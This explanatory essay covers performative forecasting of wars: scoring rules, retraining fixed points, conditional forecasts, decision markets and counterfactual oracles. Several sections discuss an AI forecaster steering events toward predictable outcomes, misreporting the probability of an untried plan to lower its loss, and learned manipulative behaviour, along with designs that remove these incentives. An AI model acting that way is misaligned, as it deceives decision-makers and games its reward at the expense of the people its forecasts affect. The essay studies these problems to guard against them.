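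With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee even a nearly honest forecast. For each rule, some response function will produce errors above a certain minimum, which grows in proportion to the forecaster's influence when that influence is small. This limit applies to the forecast that would help the leaders of A and B most, which distinguishes an attack by A, an attack by B and peace. They can avoid double counting only if the forecast separates the two attacks.

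### Retraining can end at a forecast nobody chose

An AI can also arrive at 88% without any incentive to raise its score by influencing people. Developers often retrain a model as new data come in, and those data include events that its earlier predictions changed. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) analyses what happens when developers do this repeatedly. In each round, they fit the next model to the outcomes that followed the last model's predictions, as if the predictions had not affected those outcomes. For a single probability, each new announcement equals f of the previous one, as it did for the AI's corrected forecasts in the scenario.

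A model is *performatively stable* if retraining it on the outcomes it produces gives the same model. When the forecast is a single probability scored by a strictly proper rule, it is stable exactly when it is a fixed point.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that if outcomes respond weakly enough to predictions, retraining converges on one stable point wherever it starts. With the Brier score and a single probability, this means that raising the announced probability by one percentage point must always change the actual risk by less than one point. The middle part of the curve for A and B has a slope of 2, so the guarantee does not apply, and retraining moves forecasts that start below 52% to 14.3% and those that start above it to 88%. The endpoint depends on the first forecast, which may be based on a handful of old crises, and not on any preference for war expressed by the developers or in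 the training data.

Sometimes retraining never settles on a stable forecast. In an example from the same paper, an event always happens if the forecast is below 50% and never happens otherwise. A government would produce this pattern if it prevented war whenever the forecast was at least 50% and never acted on a lower one. The retrained forecasts would alternate between certain war and certain peace, and each would be wrong.

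Systems that learn continuously can reach stable points too. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves this for any learning algorithm whose average loss comes to match that of the best single model in hindsight.

Oesterheld and colleagues think this kind of training could be safer than rewarding a forecaster for its final score, because the system treats the outcomes as given and so doesn't pick a fixed point to improve its score. They show that prediction markets also end up close to a fixed point if each trader is a small part of the market. This removes the motive for steering, but A and B could still reach 88% by accident.

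A stable forecast can also be nearly worthless. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes cases in which retraining settles on the model with the worst possible loss. Suppose that a forecast of 50% leads to a 50% risk of war, and that each percentage point added to or subtracted from the forecast moves the risk 0.75 points in the same direction. Retraining leads to a forecast of 50%, which is honest but no more informative than a coin toss. Announcing 0% would reduce the risk to 12.5% and halve the expected loss.

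### Predict-O-Matic and the fear of accidental steering

Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) is about a company with a machine that can predict almost anything. Its characters disagree about whether an AI trained only to predict the past could start steering events once people use it. An intern argues that several self-fulfilling predictions may be equally valid, so the machine must somehow choose between them. A mathematician replies that ordinary training only moves the machine's answers closer to what happened, so they might cycle without ever reaching a self-fulfilling prediction. An engineer suggests that the machine might even end up increasing prediction errors. Demski has said that none of the characters was meant to be right.

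*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger et al., 2023) explains why training on past data doesn't settle whether a model will take the influence of its own predictions into account. The training data contain no events that the model's predictions influenced, and none that they should have influenced but didn't, so training neither rewards nor penalises the model for considering that influence. How it answers a question about the future therefore depends on how it generalises. The data do contain many examples of people reasoning about the effects of their own predictions.

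If the model takes into account how its prediction affects events, it has an incentive to pick a prediction that makes the outcome very certain, even if its only goal is the accuracy of its current answer. Hubinger and colleagues worry that, because living people are harder to predict than dead people, highly predictable worlds are generally not good.

If people refused to act on forecasts that led somewhere terrible, the model could favour futures that merely look good to the people reading about them. Some forecasts of bad outcomes would also come true even though everyone could see where they led. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a predicted fall in share prices. Investors would rather prices rose, but each is better off selling before the others do. The leaders of A and B are in the same position, since neither wants war but each would rather strike first than be struck.

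In the discussion of *some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist*, one participant objects that training should stop a model from giving worse answers now to make later questions easier, because those answers are errors and training corrects errors. This is a good argument against that behaviour, but it is much weaker against a forecaster that announces 88% to A and B. That forecast is accurate, so training has no error to correct.

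The concern remains theoretical. Hubinger and colleagues think models could plausibly try to maximise accuracy in this way, but don't assume that they generally will. One remedy they propose is to ask the model what would happen if nobody saw its forecast. They also note that if designers could specify the outcomes they wanted and reward predictions that brought them about, the result would be an agent instead of a predictor.

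### Forecasts for each possible action

A forecaster can avoid some of these problems by saying what will happen under each action the reader might take. Boeken and colleagues illustrate this with Covid-19. In their example, policymakers impose social distancing if the forecast puts the chance of a large outbreak above 50%. No single probability can be right, because an outbreak is certain without distancing and impossible with it. The same problem arose with the government that sent mediators only at an announced risk of 50%.

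A conditional forecast avoids this problem. "Many cases without distancing, few cases with it" is correct both before the policymakers read it and after they act. The mediating government can avoid the problem the same way, because "60% without mediators and 10% with them" is right whatever it decides.

This works only if the forecast affects the outcome solely through the actions it lists. Boeken and colleagues prove that this condition is sufficient and, without further assumptions, also necessary. If the forecast can affect the outcome in any other way, a correct forecast may not exist. They concede that the condition may be hard to justify in practice, and for war it is very hard to justify. A public forecast for A and B might bring in mediators and also frighten a general into moving aircraft. The figure of "10% with mediators" would then depend on what the forecaster had announced.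 To restore the condition, the forecast would have to cover every combination of mediation, alerts and private fears through which it could affect the outcome.

Even when the condition holds, the forecaster may gain by lying about the action that nobody takes. Boeken and colleagues adapt an example from Othman and Sandholm, applied here to two peace plans for the river valley. Plan 1 has a 50% chance of success and plan 2 has a 25% chance, and the mediators will adopt whichever has the better forecast. If the forecaster is honest, they adopt plan 1, and the expected Brier loss is 0.25. If the forecaster claims that plan 1 has only a 20% chance, they adopt plan 2, and the expected loss falls to 0.1875, because an outcome with a 25% chance is easier to predict than one with a 50% chance. The mediators don't discover the lie because they never try plan 1.

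Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary proper scoring rules can't in general ensure that honest forecasts score best when forecasts affect decisions. If the grader doesn't know how forecasts lead to decisions, there is always some decision process under which the forecaster scores best with a wrong forecast, even about the outcome of the action people actually take.

### Ways to reward conditional forecasts

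One solution is to reward the forecaster for good outcomes, with a small bonus for accuracy. Suppose success is worth 1 and failure 0, and the bonus is 0.2 × (1 − Brier loss). An honest forecaster of the two peace plans can expect 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.65. A forecaster who told the lie about plan 1 could now expect only 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.8125, or about 0.41.

This works only if the mediators always choose the plan that looks best given the forecast, and the designer knows what they value. The designer must also know that the best plan beats any other by more than some minimum amount, and keep the bonus below that amount. Here the plans differ by 0.25, so a bonus of up to 0.2 is safe.

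These assumptions don't fit two hostile governments well, because a success for A may be a defeat for B. Rewarding a forecaster for results is also risky if the forecast has effects beyond the listed actions. A forecaster that gave A and B the same number, and was rewarded whenever peace held, would do best by announcing the false figure of 30%.

Boeken and colleagues' other main solution is to grade only the error and ignore how uncertain the outcome was. The announcements of 14.3%, 52% and 88% would then all earn a perfect grade, so the forecaster would have no reason to misreport or to prefer either war or peace.

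The difficulty is that a single outcome doesn't reveal the true probability. If war follows a share w of n comparable cases with the same announcement p, an unbiased estimate of the squared error is

(w − p)² − w(1 − w)/(n − 1).

With one war in ten crises after announcements of 30%, the estimate is 0.04 − 0.01 = 0.03. The formula needs at least two cases for each action people take, and in practice many more to give a stable answer, but A and B have only one crisis.

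Conditional forecasts can also solve the retraining problem. If the forecast affects events only through the listed actions, one round of retraining produces a correct model, and further rounds don't change it. But every action must still have some chance of being taken, whatever the forecast is, so that the data include its results. For a war forecaster, governments would sometimes have to refuse mediation they expected to work, or attack when the forecast gave them no reason to.

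Another option, proposed by Hudson (2024) in *Joint Scoring Rules*, is to have several forecasters make conditional predictions and reward each for doing better than the others. Steering the mediators towards the more predictable plan makes the task easier for every forecaster, so it gives none of them an advantage. Hudson proves that this competition removes the incentive to influence the choice, and that the decision-maker can then identify the action they prefer. In a simple simulated environment, competitive training made predictions more accurate, led to better decisions and could remove manipulative behaviour the forecasters had already learned.

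### The missing test on real models

No study published in 2026 appears to have relaxed the requirements that Boeken and colleagues set out. No published experiment seems to have tested whether a language model in public use exploits its influence over the events it forecasts.

The closest work concerns an earlier step, whether AI forecasts influence human forecasters. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) uses Metaculus questions that were open both before and after the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. For each question, it measures how far the human forecast moved after the release and whether it moved towards the answer a language model gives. It uses a regression to try to separate the AI's influence from the changes one would expect as people learned more about the event. Even a strong influence would show only that people follow AI forecasts, not that a model had chosen its forecast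 because people would follow it.

Researchers could test that without a real crisis. They could tell a model how its readers will react to each possible forecast and that its answer will be graded with the Brier score, then see whether it announces 14.3%, 22.2% or 88%.

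## Judging forecasts of wars that did not happen

When a warning leads someone to prevent a war, it looks like a false alarm in the forecaster's record. Handel described this paradox for a single warning. A longer record doesn't solve the problem, because the same distortion occurs every time someone acts on a forecast.

### How preventive action distorts a record

Suppose 100 crises each carry a 30% risk of war if nobody acts, and a forecaster correctly announces 30% each time. Governments respond to every forecast, and their actions halve the risk, so about 15 wars follow. An analyst who doesn't know about the actions will think the forecaster badly overconfident, because a true risk of 30% would produce 15 or fewer wars less than once in 1,000 such records. The forecaster's average Brier loss is 0.15. A rival who announced 15% every time would have a lower loss, 0.1275, but anyone who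 relied on the rival's number would underestimate the danger of doing nothing by half.

The size of the distortion depends on how often governments act on warnings. If they act on only one in ten, 28 or 29 wars follow, and the forecaster's record looks almost right.

Developers who retrain a model on such a record teach it to warn too little. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) analyses this problem in medicine. In one of its examples, a risk score shows that a drug makes emergency hospital admission more likely, so doctors take patients off the drug. If analysts then fit a new score to the patients' original prescriptions and their later admissions, the drug looks safer than it is.

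A model retrained on the 100 crises, 15 of which ended in war, would announce a 15% risk. Suppose governments do less to prevent war when the forecast is lower, so that the actual risk is 30% minus half the announced risk. Announcing 15% then leads to an actual risk of 22.5%, the next model announces 22.5%, and after several more rounds the forecasts settle at 20%. The model is then accurate and retraining no longer changes it, but 20 of every 100 crises end in war instead of 15.

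Liley and colleagues also show that a better model can look worse once people act on it, so an organisation might reject an improvement.

Prevention can also discourage forecasters from investigating. *Optimal Information Acquisition Under Intervention* (2023) studies a forecaster who is rewarded for accuracy while a well-informed policymaker counteracts whatever danger arises. The policymaker's actions make the outcome vary less, so the forecaster gains little by investigating and relies mostly on what everyone already knows.

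### What early-warning systems publish and how researchers test them

Several public systems forecast armed conflict, mostly within countries. One is the Violence Early Warning System (ViEWS), a research project whose forecasts some international organisations and governments consult. For *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (2024), ViEWS invited research teams to forecast how many deaths the Uppsala Conflict Data Program, an academic record of armed conflict, would count, and to estimate how uncertain their forecasts were. The teams published their models before the test period began, so they could not adjust them to fit the outcome.

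Conflict Forecast, a website by the economists Hannes Mueller and Christopher Rauh, covers about 180 countries. It estimates the risk that a country will go from a month with no deaths from political violence to a month with some, and the risk that monthly deaths will rise above five per million inhabitants. Its model combines the Uppsala data with millions of newspaper articles.

In *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention* (2021), Mueller and Rauh test their model using only what a policymaker would have known at the time. They train it on data up to a certain date, compare its forecasts with what happened next, then add the new data and repeat. This keeps later events out of the forecasts, but a high score can still come from easy cases. In their data, the chance that violence will restart is close to 40% just after a conflict ends, but after ten years of peace it is only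 about 0.2% a month. Almost 90% of outbreaks come within two years of the previous conflict.

Warnings about rare events are mostly false alarms, even when the model is good. Mueller and Rauh (2016), in *Why we fail to prevent civil wars*, describe a model that catches 90% of new civil wars but raises an alarm in 20% of the country-years (one country observed for one year) in which none begins. Civil wars begin in about 2% of country-years, so in 1,000 country-years the model would catch 18 of 20 wars and raise 196 false alarms. That is about 12 warnings, correct and false together, for each war it catches.

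Neither kind of test corrects for preventive action. The ViEWS teams had to predict recorded deaths, whatever governments did to reduce them. Mueller and Rauh define a false positive as a warning that "has not materialised", so a correct warning counts as a false positive if someone then prevents the war. A model trained on such data estimates the risk given the usual amount of prevention. That estimate can be useful, but readers who mistake it for the risk without prevention will underestimate the danger of doing nothing.

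*The Power and Limits of Data for Peace* (Bressan, 2024) explains that officials using the European Union's conflict warning system combine a statistical ranking of countries with intelligence and expert judgement, list 20 countries each year, and choose 10 as priorities for prevention. The developers tuned the model to produce false alarms rather than miss conflicts. Bressan thinks the system's weakness is that nothing ensures sustained action after a warning, and calls for a thorough evaluation of the preventive measures. Because follow-up is weak, prevention probably distorts the system's measured accuracy only slightly for now, but the distortion would grow if the system became better at preventing wars.

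Public forecasts can distort the data in another way. GESDA's *Predicting the onset of armed conflict* warns that they may reveal the thresholds at which outsiders are likely to intervene. An armed group that knew such a threshold could try to keep the visible signs of danger just below it.

These systems offer little evidence about crises like the one between A and B. Bressan notes that the EU's statistical model is better at detecting civil wars than a great power's decision to invade its neighbour.

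### What forecasting is worth for prevention

In *If You Only Have a Hammer*, Mueller, Rauh and colleagues (2024) also estimate how much forecasts are worth to governments that want to prevent conflict. Their model divides countries into 12 stages, from stable peace to intense violence. A policymaker can pay to make a move towards violence less likely and a move towards peace more likely. They estimate the gain from using forecasts in this way at more than 60% of GDP.

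*The Urgency of Conflict Prevention* (Mueller, Rauh and colleagues, 2024), a working paper from the International Monetary Fund, estimates that each dollar spent on prevention returns $26 to $75 in countries without recent violence and up to $103 in high-risk countries that have recently suffered it. Once violence is intense, a dollar returns $27. The returns are high largely because wars tend to recur, so preventing one may prevent several.

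These figures come from a simulation and depend on its assumptions:

- An intervention is 10% effective at shifting a country's chances towards peace.
- It costs at least $3 per inhabitant per year, and more where the expected number of deaths is higher.
- A life is worth $900,000.
- Governments act within three months of a forecast.

How well interventions work matters most when warnings are often false. If there are 12 warnings for each war, and intervening has a 10% chance of preventing a war that would otherwise happen, a government would have to intervene about 120 times to prevent one war. This is worthwhile only if a war costs more than 120 times as much as an intervention. If interventions worked half the time, 24 would be enough. But a record that counts prevented wars as false alarms can't show how often interventions work.

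Mueller and Rauh found a partial solution by using the forecasts to choose a comparison group. *Building Bridges to Peace* studied 440 power-sharing agreements, which give rival groups a part in government, and estimates that they made violence 8% less frequent and 18% less intense. In the later, published version, Mueller and Rauh (2024) matched countries by their risk of conflict before an agreement. Mueller and colleagues add that forecasts from the month before an agreement were systematically too pessimistic about the following year. This error is evidence that the agreements worked.

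Evidence from matching is not conclusive, because two sides that sign an agreement may already be tired of fighting, even if newspapers haven't reported it. Matching also needs a dated, public action. If a president prevents a war with a private telephone call, researchers have nothing to match.

Governments still make little systematic use of prevention, according to a seminar summary of *If You Only Have a Hammer*. But the Janeway Institute's *Dynamic early warning of conflict* reports that the British Foreign Office now has access to the team's forecasts and cost model. If officials act on them, they will need to record what they did and when, or nobody will be able to interpret later errors in the forecasts.

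### Conditional forecasts and causal forecasts

Conditional forecasts can remove some of the distortion. The blog post *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* recommends them for this kind of danger. In the 100 crises, the forecaster would announce "30% if no one mediates, 15% if someone does". If all 100 were mediated and 15 led to war, that would support the 15% forecast.

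If mediators always come, outcomes cannot test a forecast of what would happen without them, so a forecaster could say "90% chance of war if no one mediates" for years without being contradicted.

*Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction* (2020), a paper on medical alerts, points out that records from before an intervention existed contain no information about its effects. If the records include the intervention, analysts can sometimes estimate how a different policy would have performed.

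Even when some crises are mediated and others are not, comparing the two groups can be misleading. Suppose that, without mediation, 50 severe crises each have a 50% risk of war and 50 mild ones each have a 10% risk. Mediation halves the risk in both, but mediators go to 40 of the severe crises and only 10 of the mild ones. About 21% of the mediated crises would then be expected to end in war, compared with 18% of the others, so mediation would appear to raise the risk.

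| | Crises | Expected wars | Risk of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| With mediation | 40 severe, 10 mild | 10.5 | 21% |
| Without mediation | 10 severe, 40 mild | 9 | 18% |

The conditional forecast "21% if someone mediates, 18% if no one does" is accurate, but a leader who took it as advice would not send mediators. A *causal forecast* states what would happen if someone changed only the action. For these 100 crises, it would give a 15% chance of war if mediators went to all of them and 30% if they went to none.

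In Alexander's example, a bad economy helps the Democrats win an election and then continues, so a Democratic victory predicts a bad economy without causing it. One remedy is to make the forecast's conditions more detailed. Within the severe crises above, the risk is 25% with mediation and 50% without, so a forecaster who knows how severe a crisis is gets the effect of mediation right.

Ten yes-or-no conditions produce 1,024 combinations to forecast. That would be unreasonable to ask of people, but it might add only somewhat to the cost of using an AI. Alexander reports that at least one company tries something similar, but nobody has studied how well it works. The method will probably fail when mediators know about a danger that the forecaster doesn't, which may be common in secret diplomacy.

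### Decision markets

A decision market lets traders bet on what would follow each possible action, and the decision-maker then takes the action with the best predicted outcome. The organisers have to refund bets on the other actions, because there is no outcome to settle those bets.

These refunds make it easy to manipulate the market. If traders are sure that mediators will go, they can bet that war is certain without mediators and get their money back. The price then reflects what traders want the government to do. Such bets are risky only if every action has some chance of being chosen. For example, the government could use a lottery to follow the market 95% of the time and do the opposite 5% of the time. The organisers would multiply gains and losses on the unlikely action by 20, so that traders had as much reason to be accurate about it as if it were certain.

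The lottery also keeps differences in severity from biasing the comparison, because chance decides which crises get no mediators. But it is hard to defend. If mediation cuts the risk of war from 30% to 15%, withholding it from 5 crises in every 100 causes 0.75 additional wars on average. To estimate the risk without mediation to within a standard error of 5 percentage points, researchers would need about 84 crises without mediators. If mediation were withheld from 5% of crises, this would take 1,680 crises and cause about 13 additional wars.

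In some fields a decision-maker can try two actions at once. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) suggests funding both the research project an AI recommends and another chosen at random, then rewarding the AI according to how much better its choice did. Mediation can't be tested this way, because nobody can both send mediators to a crisis and keep them away from it.

### A forecaster that earns nothing when people read its answer

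An *oracle*, in this literature, is an AI that only answers questions. Armstrong and O'Rourke propose a *counterfactual oracle*, which answers as if it expected nobody to read what it wrote. Occasionally, by chance, the system hides an answer from everyone. They call this an erasure. An automatic process later compares the hidden answer with what happened. The oracle's reward is

I × S,

where S is its score under a proper scoring rule, and I is 1 after an erasure and 0 if people read the answer.

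The oracle can earn a reward only when nobody has read its forecast, so it does best by announcing the baseline risk, which is 20% for A and B. It gains nothing by announcing 88%, because the system grades that answer only when neither leader has heard it. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) makes the same point with a causal diagram in which readers' reactions have no effect on the reward, which removes the incentive to make self-fulfilling forecasts.

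Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 invented companies. If people read a forecast, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. For example, a company that would otherwise have made 6 made 7.8 if people read a forecast of 6. With training, the network's error fell to zero for hidden forecasts but not for those people read.

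This error is deliberate, and readers would have to understand that the forecast describes a world in which nobody has read it. The design also removes the oracle's motive for steering events, but an honest forecast can still affect them. If the baseline risk were 45%, the oracle would announce that figure, and double counting could still lead A or B to strike.

In war forecasting, an erasure sometimes withholds a real warning. People might die because a random draw kept their government from learning of an attack. Liley and colleagues raise the same objection to their medical version of this remedy, a "hold-out" group of patients for whom nobody calculates a risk score. These patients lose any benefit the score would have brought.

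The objection is strongest when leaders respond to warnings with precautions, and weaker when a warning might provoke an attack. In the scenario, hiding a forecast of 45% keeps the risk at 20%, whereas publishing it raises the risk to 38%. But nobody can be sure in advance which kind of crisis they face, and few governments would accept a forecaster that might hide forecasts from them.

The method also works only if nobody asks another oracle the same question after an erasure. Otherwise, the first oracle would be rewarded for predicting a world in which people had read the second one's answer. But with several companies selling forecasts for a few dollars, a government that received no answer would ask elsewhere. The rarity of wars is at least as serious a problem. If the system hid 5% of its forecasts, 100 crises would give it only five graded answers to learn from.

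### Substitutes for withholding a warning

One alternative is a *sealed forecast*, which a second forecaster writes down, dates and keeps secret while governments receive warnings from their usual sources. The sealed forecast can't affect events, so an ordinary proper scoring rule rewards honesty. Governments lose little if their existing warnings are as good. But the outcome still depends on how they respond to those warnings, so a good sealed forecast would predict 15 wars in the 100 crises. Its score would measure skill at predicting the danger and the response together.

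Developers could also hide only the answers to low-stakes questions, such as whether two foreign ministers will meet or a border crossing will close for a day. Nobody is harmed if these forecasts stay secret, and there are enough such events to test a system properly. The results could show that the system answers honestly under this kind of reward, but not that it estimates the baseline risk of war well or would behave the same way when the stakes are high.

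*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposes a version in which erasures happen only inside the AI's planning. The system works out what would follow if nobody read its answer, then always gives that answer to its readers, so no government loses a warning. But everyone has to trust the system's model of a world that never occurs, and the outcomes of wars and crises provide no direct check on that model.

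None of these substitutes gives direct evidence about the baseline risk, as real erasures would. They would still be more useful than counting how often alarms came true, as long as governments also recorded which warnings they acted on.

### Can AI forecast the effects of an action?

Skill at ordinary forecasting doesn't guarantee skill at conditional forecasting. Alexander reports that, about a year before November 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions. The systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions, as though they didn't fully understand what a condition was. The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement but thought the systems were still worse at conditional questions than the best superforecasters. They would not guess whether the systems were better than an average intelligent person. The institute expected a better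 measurement within a few months.

For causal questions, the institute uses Freeciv, a free strategy game modelled on *Civilization*, in which players build cities, develop technology and fight wars. A researcher can save a game, change one thing and play it again, and so see what happens both with and without the change. In *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026), an AI reads a report on a game at turn 60 and forecasts its state at up to seven later points, the last at turn 270. Questions include whether a civilisation will have more than 25 cities by a certain turn.

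Lee and colleagues switched a civilisation's government to a republic in some copies of a game and added 500 gold to its treasury in others. They then asked nine models for forecasts, both with and without telling them about the change. Each model's forecasts were closer, on average, to the outcome of the altered game when it was told about the change. The gains were 0.029 to 0.057 for the republic and 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold.

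These are modest improvements. On ordinary yes-or-no questions, the nine models' average Brier losses ranged from 0.220 to 0.313, while always answering 50% would have scored 0.25. The models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

As a check, the researchers also gave Claude Opus 4.5 a condition that changed nothing. Its loss was 0.165, almost the same as the 0.169 without any condition. With the real change of government, the loss rose to 0.360. Lee and colleagues conclude that the model was responding to the content of the condition and not merely to the word "if". But a loss of 0.360 is much worse than guessing, so the check does not show that the model adjusted its answers well.

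The game allows a better way to grade forecasts, which the researchers propose as future work. They could replay the same position many times with different random events and compare a forecast of 30%, for example, with the share of replays in which the predicted event happened.

It is less clear how far the results apply outside the game. Alexander suggests that the gaps between ordinary, conditional and causal forecasting may be similar in Freeciv and in the real world, even though the real world is harder to predict. Lee and colleagues caution that the game's computer-controlled civilisations follow fixed rules, so skill at predicting them may not carry over to opponents who adapt as people do. Those civilisations also never see the forecasts, so to measure a response curve, researchers would need players who read the forecast of war before deciding whether to attack.
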